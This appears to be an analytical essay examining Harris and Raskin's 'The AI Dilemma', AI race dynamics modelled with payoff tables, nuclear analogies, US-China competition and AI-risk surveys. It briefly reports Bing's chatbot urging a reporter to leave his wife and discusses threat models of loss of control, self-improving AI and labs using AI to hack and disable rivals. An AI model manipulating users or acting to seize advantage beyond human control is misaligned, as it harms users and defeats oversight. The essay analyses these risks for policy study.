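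In 2026, on The Great Simplification, Harris called social media a "little baby AI" that only chose the order of posts and still wrecked democracies. He was implying that more capable AI would do worse. But some of the harm from feeds came from the software's limited ability, since it could count clicks and not tell what people valued. The language model that Piccardi and colleagues used on X could identify hostile posts and move them down the feed. More capable AI can also help criminals do more harm, so greater capability can make matters better or worse.

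The New York Times essay makes a more modest version of the inference, asking on what basis anyone should believe that humanity can align the new systems to its benefit. One failure is a poor basis for predicting another, but it is a good reason to distrust assurances that everything will sort itself out. This version also better fits the purpose of the talk, in which Harris and Raskin warned of a second loss because they thought their audience could still prevent it.

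Harari later drew on a longer historical record at a public event with Raskin in October 2024, which the Center for Humane Technology transcribed in *Yuval Noah Harari*. Responding to the common reply that people once feared trains and cars as well, he agreed that life was much better in 2000 than in 1800 by almost every measure except the health of the planet. But nobody in 1800 knew how to build an industrial society, he said, and people tried empires and totalitarian regimes before they found something better. He gave humanity a C-minus for how it handled industrialization. An observer in 1942 could easily have concluded that humanity had lost to industrial technology, yet the full record suggests a long and terrible period followed by a recovery. That is a frightening forecast for AI, but a different one from "humanity lost".

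### Entanglement and the problem of acting early

The evidence about social media supports a weaker form of the claim about entanglement, which is that it made action slow and expensive but not impossible. The product market trap on American campuses is the kind of dependence that Harris described. But two juries and a settlement with 47 states have since forced changes on Meta that would have seemed unlikely in 2023. These changes came roughly twenty years after Facebook opened to the general public.

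A government that acts before entanglement has to guess at the harm it is trying to prevent, a drawback that Harris and Raskin barely discussed. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become too embedded to change easily, which is the problem of entanglement.

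Harris and Raskin argue that people can predict AI's effects fairly well from incentives. At the 2024 event Raskin quoted the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Harris described the talk as an attempt to prove that AI's effects are predictable. Social media therefore also serves as evidence that the method works, but that evidence is mixed. In 2013 Harris correctly expected companies to compete by exploiting human weaknesses, as they later did with autoplay, streaks and endless short videos. But incentives were a poor guide to how whole societies would react, and his claims about what those designs would do to politics have held up much less well.

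The claim that society does not yet depend on AI was also certain to become false. The speakers pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook, and that Microsoft was already building it into the Windows taskbar. If entanglement removes the chance to act, very little time was left.

### Races that did not end in tragedy

Raskin's wording of the third rule is too strong. Chipmakers raced for decades to build faster processors, with no agreement to hold back, and the result was cheap computers. A defender could reply that safety laws, professional norms and demanding customers restrained the chipmakers, and that these are forms of coordination. But if everything that can restrain a competitor counts as coordination, the rule becomes true almost by definition and no longer predicts anything.

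The payoff table for two platforms suggests a narrower rule that would be easier to defend: a race ends badly when each rival gains by lowering a standard that protects other people, and no law, lawsuit or loss of customers deters them. Determining whether AI companies are in that position requires evidence about those companies, not just the history of social media.

A single competitor can sometimes leave a race. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

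### The nuclear parallel

Harris and Raskin drew most of their hope from the history of nuclear weapons. Harris said the warnings from AI staff had felt like a 1944 call from Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He said people then would have expected the world to end or every country to get the bomb, yet only nine countries have it, and governments signed treaties to ban tests. He likened the public release of AI to testing bombs above ground.

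The treaties are consistent with the third rule, since they are examples of coordination, but they also show how limited coordination can be. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, eighteen years after the first bomb and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It ended their tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and so eliminated most of the radioactive fallout. Testing moved underground, and the world's stockpile kept growing until it reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The treaty dealt with an externality but did not end the arms race. Harris's image may fit his own proposal in a way he did not intend, because slowing public release while research continues could also move a race out of sight without ending it.

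The years before 1963 are a harder test for the rule. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons with almost no agreement between them, and no nuclear war followed. They were lucky, but each also expected to be destroyed if it attacked, and that fear restrained both without a treaty.

Raskin was wrong to say that humanity "woke up" on entering the nuclear age and created the United Nations and Bretton Woods, the system that governed international finance after World War II. Governments negotiated the Bretton Woods agreement in July 1944 and signed the UN Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test. They were responding to the Great Depression and two world wars.

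Near the end, the speakers discussed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Harris told the audience that 100 million Americans watched it in 1983, and that its broadcast in the Soviet Union in 1987 helped people in both countries see what a nuclear war would mean. In the United States, a live panel of officials, scientists and writers debated nuclear policy right after the film. Raskin wanted a similar debate about AI on national television, with the heads of the laboratories, safety experts and civic figures. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed", but its effect on policy is much harder to establish. Before the Soviet broadcast, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already met at Reykjavik and discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons.

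Whether a film like this can calm a race depends on which outcomes it makes the rivals fear. Raskin said in 2024 that the fear of everyone losing has to become greater than "the fear of me losing to you". Suppose a film convinces both rivals in the earlier payoff table that racing each other ends in ruin, so the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 0. If one side races, the other now does better by holding back, which pays 1. But if one side holds back, the other still does better by racing, which pays 4 rather than 3. Each side therefore hopes the other will give way, a situation game theorists call chicken. Mutual restraint becomes stable only if each side also expects to suffer from winning the race alone, enough to bring the 4 below 3.

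Nuclear war met that condition, because a country that struck first could expect retaliation. The harms that Harris and Raskin emphasised in 2023, such as scams, blackmail and automated fake religions, fall mostly on the public, so an executive could believe in all of them and still want to win. Loss of control over AI would hurt the winner too, but Harris and Raskin had set that danger aside.

Harris and Raskin acknowledged that AI would be harder to contain than the bomb. Nuclear weapons require uranium, Harris said, whereas AI is more like calculus, which is available to everyone. Raskin added that "nukes don't make stronger nukes" but AI makes stronger AI. The comparison with calculus is hard to reconcile with Harris's complaint that "five people at five companies" were deciding for everyone else. An agreement among five companies would be enough if no one else had the technology, but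 nearly useless if everyone did. An example they gave partly resolves this conflict. Facebook had trained a large model, which few organisations could afford to do, but within days of Facebook offering it to researchers, someone leaked it and anyone could copy it.

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) rejected the nuclear comparison altogether, arguing that it was designed to frighten people and left no room to weigh benefits. The article blamed opposition to nuclear power for higher carbon emissions. That is a fair warning that fear can hold back a useful technology, but Harris and Raskin named several benefits of AI and asked for a slower release rather than a ban.

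### What Harari added

Harari's ideas were already in the talk, where Raskin quoted him as saying that AI is to the symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. In the essay, these ideas fill the middle of the argument. The essay keeps the survey, the two contacts and entanglement, rejects the objection that slowing down would mean losing to China, and asks world leaders to "buy time" to modernise institutions. It leaves out the three rules, the nuclear parallel and almost all the demonstrations. It also softens a forecast. Raskin had told his audience that 2024 "will be the last human election", while the essay says the 2028 presidential race "might no longer be run by humans".

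The essay mentions a race to dominate the market but does not explain why a company cannot leave it. It argues instead that language is "the operating system of human culture", because laws, money, religions and nations exist through stories that people tell one another and believe. Until now, humans have made all those stories. AI can also produce language, learn its readers' weaknesses and form close relationships with them. It could therefore gain power over people without robots or violence, and democracy would suffer first because it depends on conversation.

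In "The AI Dilemma," social media is "first contact" because it was the first race that people lost. The New York Times essay instead uses the term because social media was the first time that software, rather than an editor or a friend, chose which words and images reached people. This meaning does not depend on competition, since a single company with no rivals, or a government, could use AI to shape what a population reads, and might do so more effectively.

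The weak step in the argument is from producing stories to having people accept them. A banknote has value because people trust it and a state backs it, and software could write a million constitutions without changing any law. New stories have to pass through courts, publishers, churches and ordinary readers, who ignore most of what they are offered. Harari could answer that feeds already determine much of what those readers accept. The experiments on Twitter and X partly support him, because ranking changed what people read and, slightly, what they felt. Those effects are still much smaller than the essay's "curtain of illusions" over the whole of humanity.

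Harari developed the argument in two essays of his own. The Economist published the first, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, on 28 April 2023, and the news site Ynet reprinted it. In it, he brought back the nuclear comparison and wrote that the contest for people's minds was moving from attention to intimacy. He also asked for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, to check powerful AI before release. Econlib, an economics website, called his case more sophisticated than the usual Luddite scare.

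The second essay, published in the New York Times in September 2024, mainly argues for a ban on "counterfeit humans", meaning bots that pretend to be people. The blogger Tony (2024) reproduced it in full in *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?* Harari had proposed in 2023 that AI be required to disclose that it is AI. He now argued that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not bots, and that nobody had outlawed fake humans earlier because nobody could make them. However, California passed a law in 2018 that forbids bots to pose as people to sell something or influence a vote.

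## What "race to recklessness" means, and how it differs from a race for attention

Harris brought the phrase "race to recklessness" to a mass audience in March 2023, when he and Raskin spoke to Lester Holt on NBC Nightly News. He compared ChatGPT's release four months earlier to a starting gun. Other companies, he said, then reasoned that they would "lose the race to Microsoft", which had invested heavily in ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, unless they deployed AI too. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," he told Holt, because companies could not release AI so quickly "and also get it right".

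A race becomes reckless when companies gain from speed long before their errors hurt them, or when those errors hurt other people. Haste does not always lead to recklessness, because in some markets companies suffer quickly for their mistakes. In 2016 Samsung reportedly hurried to get its Galaxy Note 7 phone into shops before Apple's next iPhone. Batteries caught fire, and the recall cost Samsung billions of dollars.

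Events in early 2023 fit Harris's description. In February Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Google hurriedly announced its own chatbot, which made a factual error in an advertisement, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, and within days Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

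Until then Google had been cautious. In *The race no one can win*, a 2026 Masters of Scale interview, Raskin said that Google had held back a system at least as good as ChatGPT. He also said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rushed to release ChatGPT because he had heard that a rival, Anthropic, was thinking of releasing a model. If this second-hand account is right, the race started because of a rumour.

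The Bing episode also shows how a race to recklessness differs from a race for attention. A feed that keeps someone scrolling past midnight is working as its designers intended. Microsoft did not want its chatbot to profess love to a journalist, and released it without knowing that it would.

Harris kept using the phrase as the danger he had in mind changed. At the DLD conference in Munich in 2025, he was still talking about companies that roll out AI "by taking many shortcuts", according to DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI*. By that November, he was warning on a podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026) used the phrase as the title of an interview with him after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic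 researcher who had warned that self-improving AI could threaten humanity within a decade.

### Three races under one name

The phrase can now refer to a race to deploy AI, a race to develop it, or a race between states. In the race to deploy, companies compete to release products to the public first. They want customers, revenue, and the habits that keep people from switching. Harris described this race to Holt, and it was the only one that he and Raskin asked anyone to slow in "The AI Dilemma".

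In the race to develop, companies compete to build more capable AI, whether or not they release it. Raskin told Masters of Scale that the laboratories automated coding first because AI that can write code can help with AI research, and so help build its own successors. The company whose AI does this first might gain a lead that keeps growing, and with it the power to hack its rivals and shut down their AI. Raskin compared the laboratories to people racing towards a cliff who find bigger weapons the closer they get. Under what he called "the Mission Impossible plan", each intends to arrive first, turn round, disable the others and stop.

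States compete for military and economic power, and no higher government sets rules for them. In September 2026, Harris described the AI race in TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026) as one of companies, countries and billionaires' egos.

These races reinforce one another. Product sales pay for the chips that development needs, and a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason not to regulate its own companies. That month the leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Harris had answered "No. It cannot work" in 2023 when Holt asked whether companies could police themselves.

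### Two laboratories and a possible disaster

A small example shows when a laboratory gains by being reckless. Two laboratories, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hurry. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of a disaster is 2%. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of a disaster rises to 10%. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of winning, and the chance of a disaster is 20%. Each laboratory loses D if there is a disaster, and the winner collects the prize only if there isn't one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

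For example, if A hurries and B is careful, A's expected prize is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, and its expected loss from a disaster is 0.1 × D. The table gives A's payoff in each case, and B's payoffs mirror them.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 49 − 0.02D | 18 − 0.1D |
| **A hurries** | 72 − 0.1D | 40 − 0.2D |

If B is careful, hurrying raises A's expected prize money by 23 and its expected losses by 0.08D, so A does better by hurrying as long as D is below about 288. If B hurries, the increases are 22 and 0.1D, so A does better by hurrying as long as D is below 220. A's best choice therefore depends on how bad a disaster would be for A.

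| Cost of a disaster to each laboratory (D) | Both careful | A hurries alone | A careful alone | Both hurry | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 62 | 8 | 20 | Hurry, whatever B does |
| 250 | 44 | 47 | −7 | −10 | Do the opposite of B |
| 400 | 41 | 32 | −22 | −40 | Be careful, whatever B does |

Below 220, the laboratories face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two platforms in the earlier example: both hurry, although both would do better if neither did. Above about 288, caution is best for each laboratory, and neither needs a treaty or regulator to choose it. Between those values, they are in a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to be the careful one.

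*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model, in which each of several teams has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of a disaster is 30%. The teams' "enmity" towards one another ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the two-laboratory example, enmity equals 100/(100 + D), so hurrying is always better when enmity is above about 0.31, and caution is always better when it is below about 0.26.

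Suppose skill varies as much between teams as safety can, and no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. At an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the chance is zero. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a D of 100, at which the two laboratories in the example still hurry. The thresholds depend on the assumptions, but in both models the danger rises with the teams' wish to beat each other.

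In this model, the chance of disaster also rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill level or both teams' levels. A team that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it.

### When racers share the disaster

In the earlier platform example, harm to users did not affect either company's choice because it did not fall on the companies. A loss of control over AI would harm its developers too. If both laboratories in the example come to believe that D is 400 rather than 100, the race ends, even though no law or technology has changed. Beliefs about danger can therefore change an AI race in a way they cannot change a race for attention.

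Harris made this point in October 2026, much as Raskin had in 2024. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris said the race changes once the fear that everyone will lose outweighs the fear of losing to a rival. If "fear" refers only to how bad each outcome would be, this claim is too optimistic. At a D of 150, a disaster is 150 worse than losing to the rival, while losing is only 100 worse than winning. Hurrying is still the better choice, because defeat is much more likely than disaster. Harris's claim is closer to the truth if fear also includes how likely each outcome seems.

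Even then, the laboratories have to agree about the danger, because the least worried one can set the pace for all of them. Suppose D is 1,000 and B thinks every chance of disaster is a tenth of what A believes. A will be careful, but B will hurry. If A is right, both face a 10% chance of disaster because of B's mistake. Such disagreement is likely even among developers who try to act responsibly, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

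*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that a shared disaster may not deter anyone, however large it is. If winner and loser suffer equally, the harm appears on both sides of each player's calculation and cancels out. Suppose the example is changed so that the chance of a disaster is 10% whether one laboratory hurries or both do. If its rival hurries, A then gets 45 − 0.1D by hurrying too and 18 − 0.1D by being careful. The expected harm is the same either way, so A will hurry even if D is a million.

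But A would still be careful if it expected B to be careful and D was above 288. The changed example therefore has two stable outcomes when D is high: both laboratories are careful, or both race. Each laboratory's beliefs about the other now matter as much as its beliefs about AI. Raskin's hopes for films and public warnings fit this version well. He told Masters of Scale that they create common knowledge, "where I know that you know that I know".

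In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep to a safe pace. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm could gain by changing course alone. The cost of disaster does not cancel out in this model, because the leading firm can reduce the danger for both by pausing.

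They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but in their older model teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. When firms can respond, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and that prospect discourages cheating.

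In both models, the decision-makers consider only their own losses. An AI company's executives could die in a global catastrophe, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, and neither the executives nor the company take into account the lives of eight billion other people. Even a laboratory with good reason to fear a disaster may therefore accept far more risk than the public would. When the harm consists of scams or lost jobs, an AI company can pass almost all of it on to others, as a social media platform does.

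### Prize, reversibility, visibility and number of rivals

Social media companies compete for attention every day and can share it, so TikTok could grow while Facebook stayed profitable. A race to develop AI might end with one winner, if AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a permanent one. Repeated competition might restrain platforms because rivals can later punish a company that breaks an agreement. AI companies would lack that restraint if one of them gained a permanent lead.

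So far, the winner has not taken everything. Several AI companies sell competing models, and the lead has passed between them. If the loser in the original two-laboratory example still received 60, caution would always be the better choice once D exceeded 55, rather than 288. A mistaken belief that the winner takes everything could therefore make laboratories reckless when they would otherwise be cautious.

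Some AI decisions are as easy to reverse as a social media platform's. Microsoft could restrict its chatbot in days because the software ran on its own computers. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, anyone can copy and run the model, and the company can't recall it. Loss of control over AI would be irreversible by definition. Harris and Raskin spoke as if AI deployment in general were hard to undo, but that is truer of published weights than of a product on a company's servers.

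The harms of social media have been hard to see because they build up slowly across millions of people, and researchers still dispute them. The features that may cause them, such as endless feeds, are visible to anyone with a phone, whereas the most advanced AI systems are inside laboratories, where outsiders cannot easily examine them. But AI can also produce sudden incidents that change minds, and these have alarmed AI executives more than any single incident alarmed the heads of social media companies. Harris told TMZ that new tests had frightened chief executives and their scientists in 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also traced the new alarm to a series of incidents and warnings.

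*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety, but only a handful of companies can afford to compete at the frontier. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually increase the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill, because a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners is more likely to win a larger field. Work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), similarly found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

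This makes the lessons of social media harder to apply to AI. Srinivasan's account of Facebook suggests that more competition might protect a platform's users. In AI, more competition could protect customers from a monopoly but also make a disaster more likely.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), University of Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race can encourage companies and governments to neglect safety, and can increase the risk of conflict, even if no race is under way. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He feared that American talk of such a race could persuade them to start.

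The history of the atomic bomb, which Harris and Raskin used as a source of hope, also supports this warning. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had scaled back its effort in 1942, but Allied investigators didn't find that out until late 1944. The American project continued even then, and almost all the scientists stayed.

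In the two-laboratory example, the effect of race talk depends on the payoffs. If D is 100, it makes no difference, because both laboratories hurry anyway. In the version with two stable outcomes, it can do great harm, because a laboratory willing to be careful will hurry once it believes its rival is hurrying. If the game is chicken, the same belief makes a laboratory more careful. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is therefore most serious when both sides would prefer restraint but each doubts the other. Harris and Raskin also have the most hope of success in that situation.

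The two men have tried to avoid fatalism. Raskin told Masters of Scale that calling an outcome inevitable is "like casting a spell", because people who believe it stop trying to prevent it. "Race to recklessness" is a better phrase than "AI race" for anyone who wants restraint, since few people want to be the most reckless. But the claim that no company can stop alone is central to CHT's argument, and it gives executives an excuse. Raskin told a story about a woman who coaches the head of a major AI company. When she raised the dangers, the executive replied that he was "just one person". Raskin thought the executive could do a lot, and he may well be right, but the reply closely resembles CHT's own account of the race.

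### A race to the top

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, offered a more hopeful theory that a company that takes safety seriously can build leading models, show that caution is compatible with commercial success and pressure its rivals to follow. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. By then, other companies' public models had narrowed the gap.

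The theory works if being careful puts a company at little disadvantage in the market. In the original two-laboratory example, hurrying raises a laboratory's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 80%. If customers distrusted hasty products so much that the chance rose only to 54%, hurrying would not be worthwhile even if D were zero, because a disaster would also destroy the prize. Business customers who fear leaks and errors may create some of this pressure, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

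Anthropic's rivals imitated some of its practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and within about eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks. But a company gives up less by publishing a framework than by delaying a product, and Anthropic's restraint in 2022 did not lead OpenAI to hold back ChatGPT. If Raskin's account is right, OpenAI hurried because it thought Anthropic might release a model.

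Raskin told Masters of Scale that people in Silicon Valley tend to believe they have better values than their competitors, and so feel a moral duty to build the technology first. Each laboratory can use this argument to justify going faster, but at most one can be right that it is the most trustworthy. Raskin still saw real differences between companies, and praised leaders such as Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for saying they would slow down if others did.

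He also gave an example of a race to the top among governments. After Australia banned social media accounts for children under 16, other countries adopted or announced similar bans, and he said these countries now have a quarter of the world's population. But Australia gave no other country an advantage by protecting its children, whereas a country or company that slows its AI work alone might give its rivals one. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he asked the whole industry to slow down together.

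### "We will lose to China"

Harris and Raskin raised this objection near the end of "The AI Dilemma". Harris said that they too wanted "to make sure we don't lose to China", and The Singju Post's transcript contains four arguments that releasing AI more slowly would help.

Harris argued that reckless deployment would weaken American society, as he believed social media had done, and that a country with an incoherent culture cannot compete. He also said that the Chinese government considered large language models unsafe because it could not control their output, and did not release them to its population. Raskin added that China was following the United States closely and relied on models that American companies had published, such as the one that leaked from Facebook. Harris also said that US export controls on advanced technology had slowed China down. By this argument, a company could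 still do its research "as fast as possible", release less and keep its lead.

The claim about Chinese caution was out of date within months. The search company Baidu presented a chatbot a week after the talk and opened it to the public that August, after new rules had taken effect. Those rules require providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. China had adopted a version of the pre-release check Harris wanted, though for reasons he would not agree with, and its companies still advanced quickly.

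Estimates differ on how quickly Chinese models catch up with American ones. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in 2026, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a smaller gap in hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, where V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

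In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored above every American model except the two newest, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up. That was probably premature, because one strong score on a general index does not outweigh the lag that several other tests had shown. American companies also released stronger models in the autumn. Chinese laboratories were still behind in late 2026, but only by months.

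Chinese developers' progress has reversed part of Raskin's argument. In 2023 he worried that they would build on American models that anyone could download. By November 2025, CAISI had found Chinese companies at the global frontier for such models, so they no longer need Facebook's. Slower American releases could still hinder them if they learn by copying the outputs of American products, as some American companies allege. The Trump administration has made threats over alleged theft of intellectual property, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

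The larger problem is that this reply to the China objection covered only the race to deploy. It reassured listeners that American laboratories could keep their lead by continuing their research at full speed. Harris now fears the race to develop, so he cannot use that reply to defend a slowdown in research. If China kept its pace, American companies with a seven-month lead could pause for about seven months before a Chinese model caught up.

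By 2026 Raskin had a different answer. He told Masters of Scale that the United States had started the race and that the two countries were racing for different things. He said the United States was trying to reach maximum power as fast as possible, while China wanted to spread AI through its economy and strengthen its society. His description of China fits Beijing's official plans, which set targets for using AI across industry, better than it fits companies like Moonshot, whose models compete directly with the best American ones.

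Raskin also expects the two governments to cooperate out of self-interest, once they see that they are not building a weapon they can control. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this requires each government to consider the other's success much less bad than a disaster. Many officials in both capitals may not think so. In early October 2026 President Donald Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although he had made progress on the subject at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He and Xi nevertheless discussed AI again in November. CHT observed in 2023 that China's government distrusted chatbots because it could not control what they said about Tiananmen Square. That may help the two leaders cooperate, because a government with that concern also has good reason to fear an AI that nobody can control.

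## The figures and forecasts of 2023, checked

Harris opened "The AI Dilemma" by telling the audience that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI, a figure he said had surprised him. He asked who would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of going down with everyone on it. According to Weiss-Blatt's critique in Techdirt, he also cited the survey on NBC, on his podcast and in the New York Times essay, and promoted the talk on Twitter with a picture of a crashed plane.

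### Half of which researchers?

The number comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the summer of 2022. It wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts put most questions to a random part of the sample, so only 162 people answered the one about losing control. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that 81 of those 162 gave a probability of 10% or higher.

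Weiss-Blatt called Harris's claim false because 81 people, some of them students, cannot represent a field of hundreds of thousands. If the 162 respondents had been a random sample of all AI researchers, the true share would probably lie between about 42% and 58%, so the small number is a lesser problem than the low response rate. Nobody knows whether the five in six who did not reply think like those who did. Weiss-Blatt also distrusted the organisers, whose funders worry about extinction from AI, and compared them to an anti-vaccine campaigner who studies vaccine safety.

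AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of these objections. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so worried researchers had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. About 95% of the people who answered a first question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Researchers who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. These are good replies, but they support a median of 5%, while Harris's statement implies a median of at least 10%. Only the question about losing control produced a median that high.

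AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with researchers from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported four results that bear on Harris's figure.

| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | People who answered | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 38% |
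| Extinction or similar, from any advance in AI | 1,321 | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from any advance in AI within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| Extinction or similar, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 51% |

Harris's number therefore held up in a sample four times as large, but he had picked the question with the highest result. More people gave at least a 10% chance to losing control of AI and humanity ending as a result than to AI ending humanity in any way. This is inconsistent, because the first outcome is included in the second and cannot be more likely. The gap in 2023 was small enough to be chance, but in 2022 the medians were 10% for loss of control and 5% for any cause, which suggests that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

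He also shortened the question. AI Impacts had asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without specifying a date, and concedes that many respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction.

Other researchers doubted that such answers mean much. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that some questions made people assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything, and that few respondents had carefully analyzed the risks. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would kill everyone.

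The estimates vary greatly with who is asked and how. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. In an experiment from the same study, people gave answers nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

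The latest criticism comes from University College London. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Of those who answered, 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, and 11% malicious use. Of all 4,260 respondents, 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. There is at least as much reason to doubt that these respondents were representative, since about 4% of the researchers invited replied. Both surveys can be right, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about scams that are happening now.

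O'Donovan and colleagues do correct the impression that AI researchers as a group are afraid, and so do other answers in the AI Impacts survey. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. When asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. Opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, though the two results are hard to compare because the surveys used different questions and samples.

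Some prominent researchers now talk much as Harris did. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

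### Would you board the plane?

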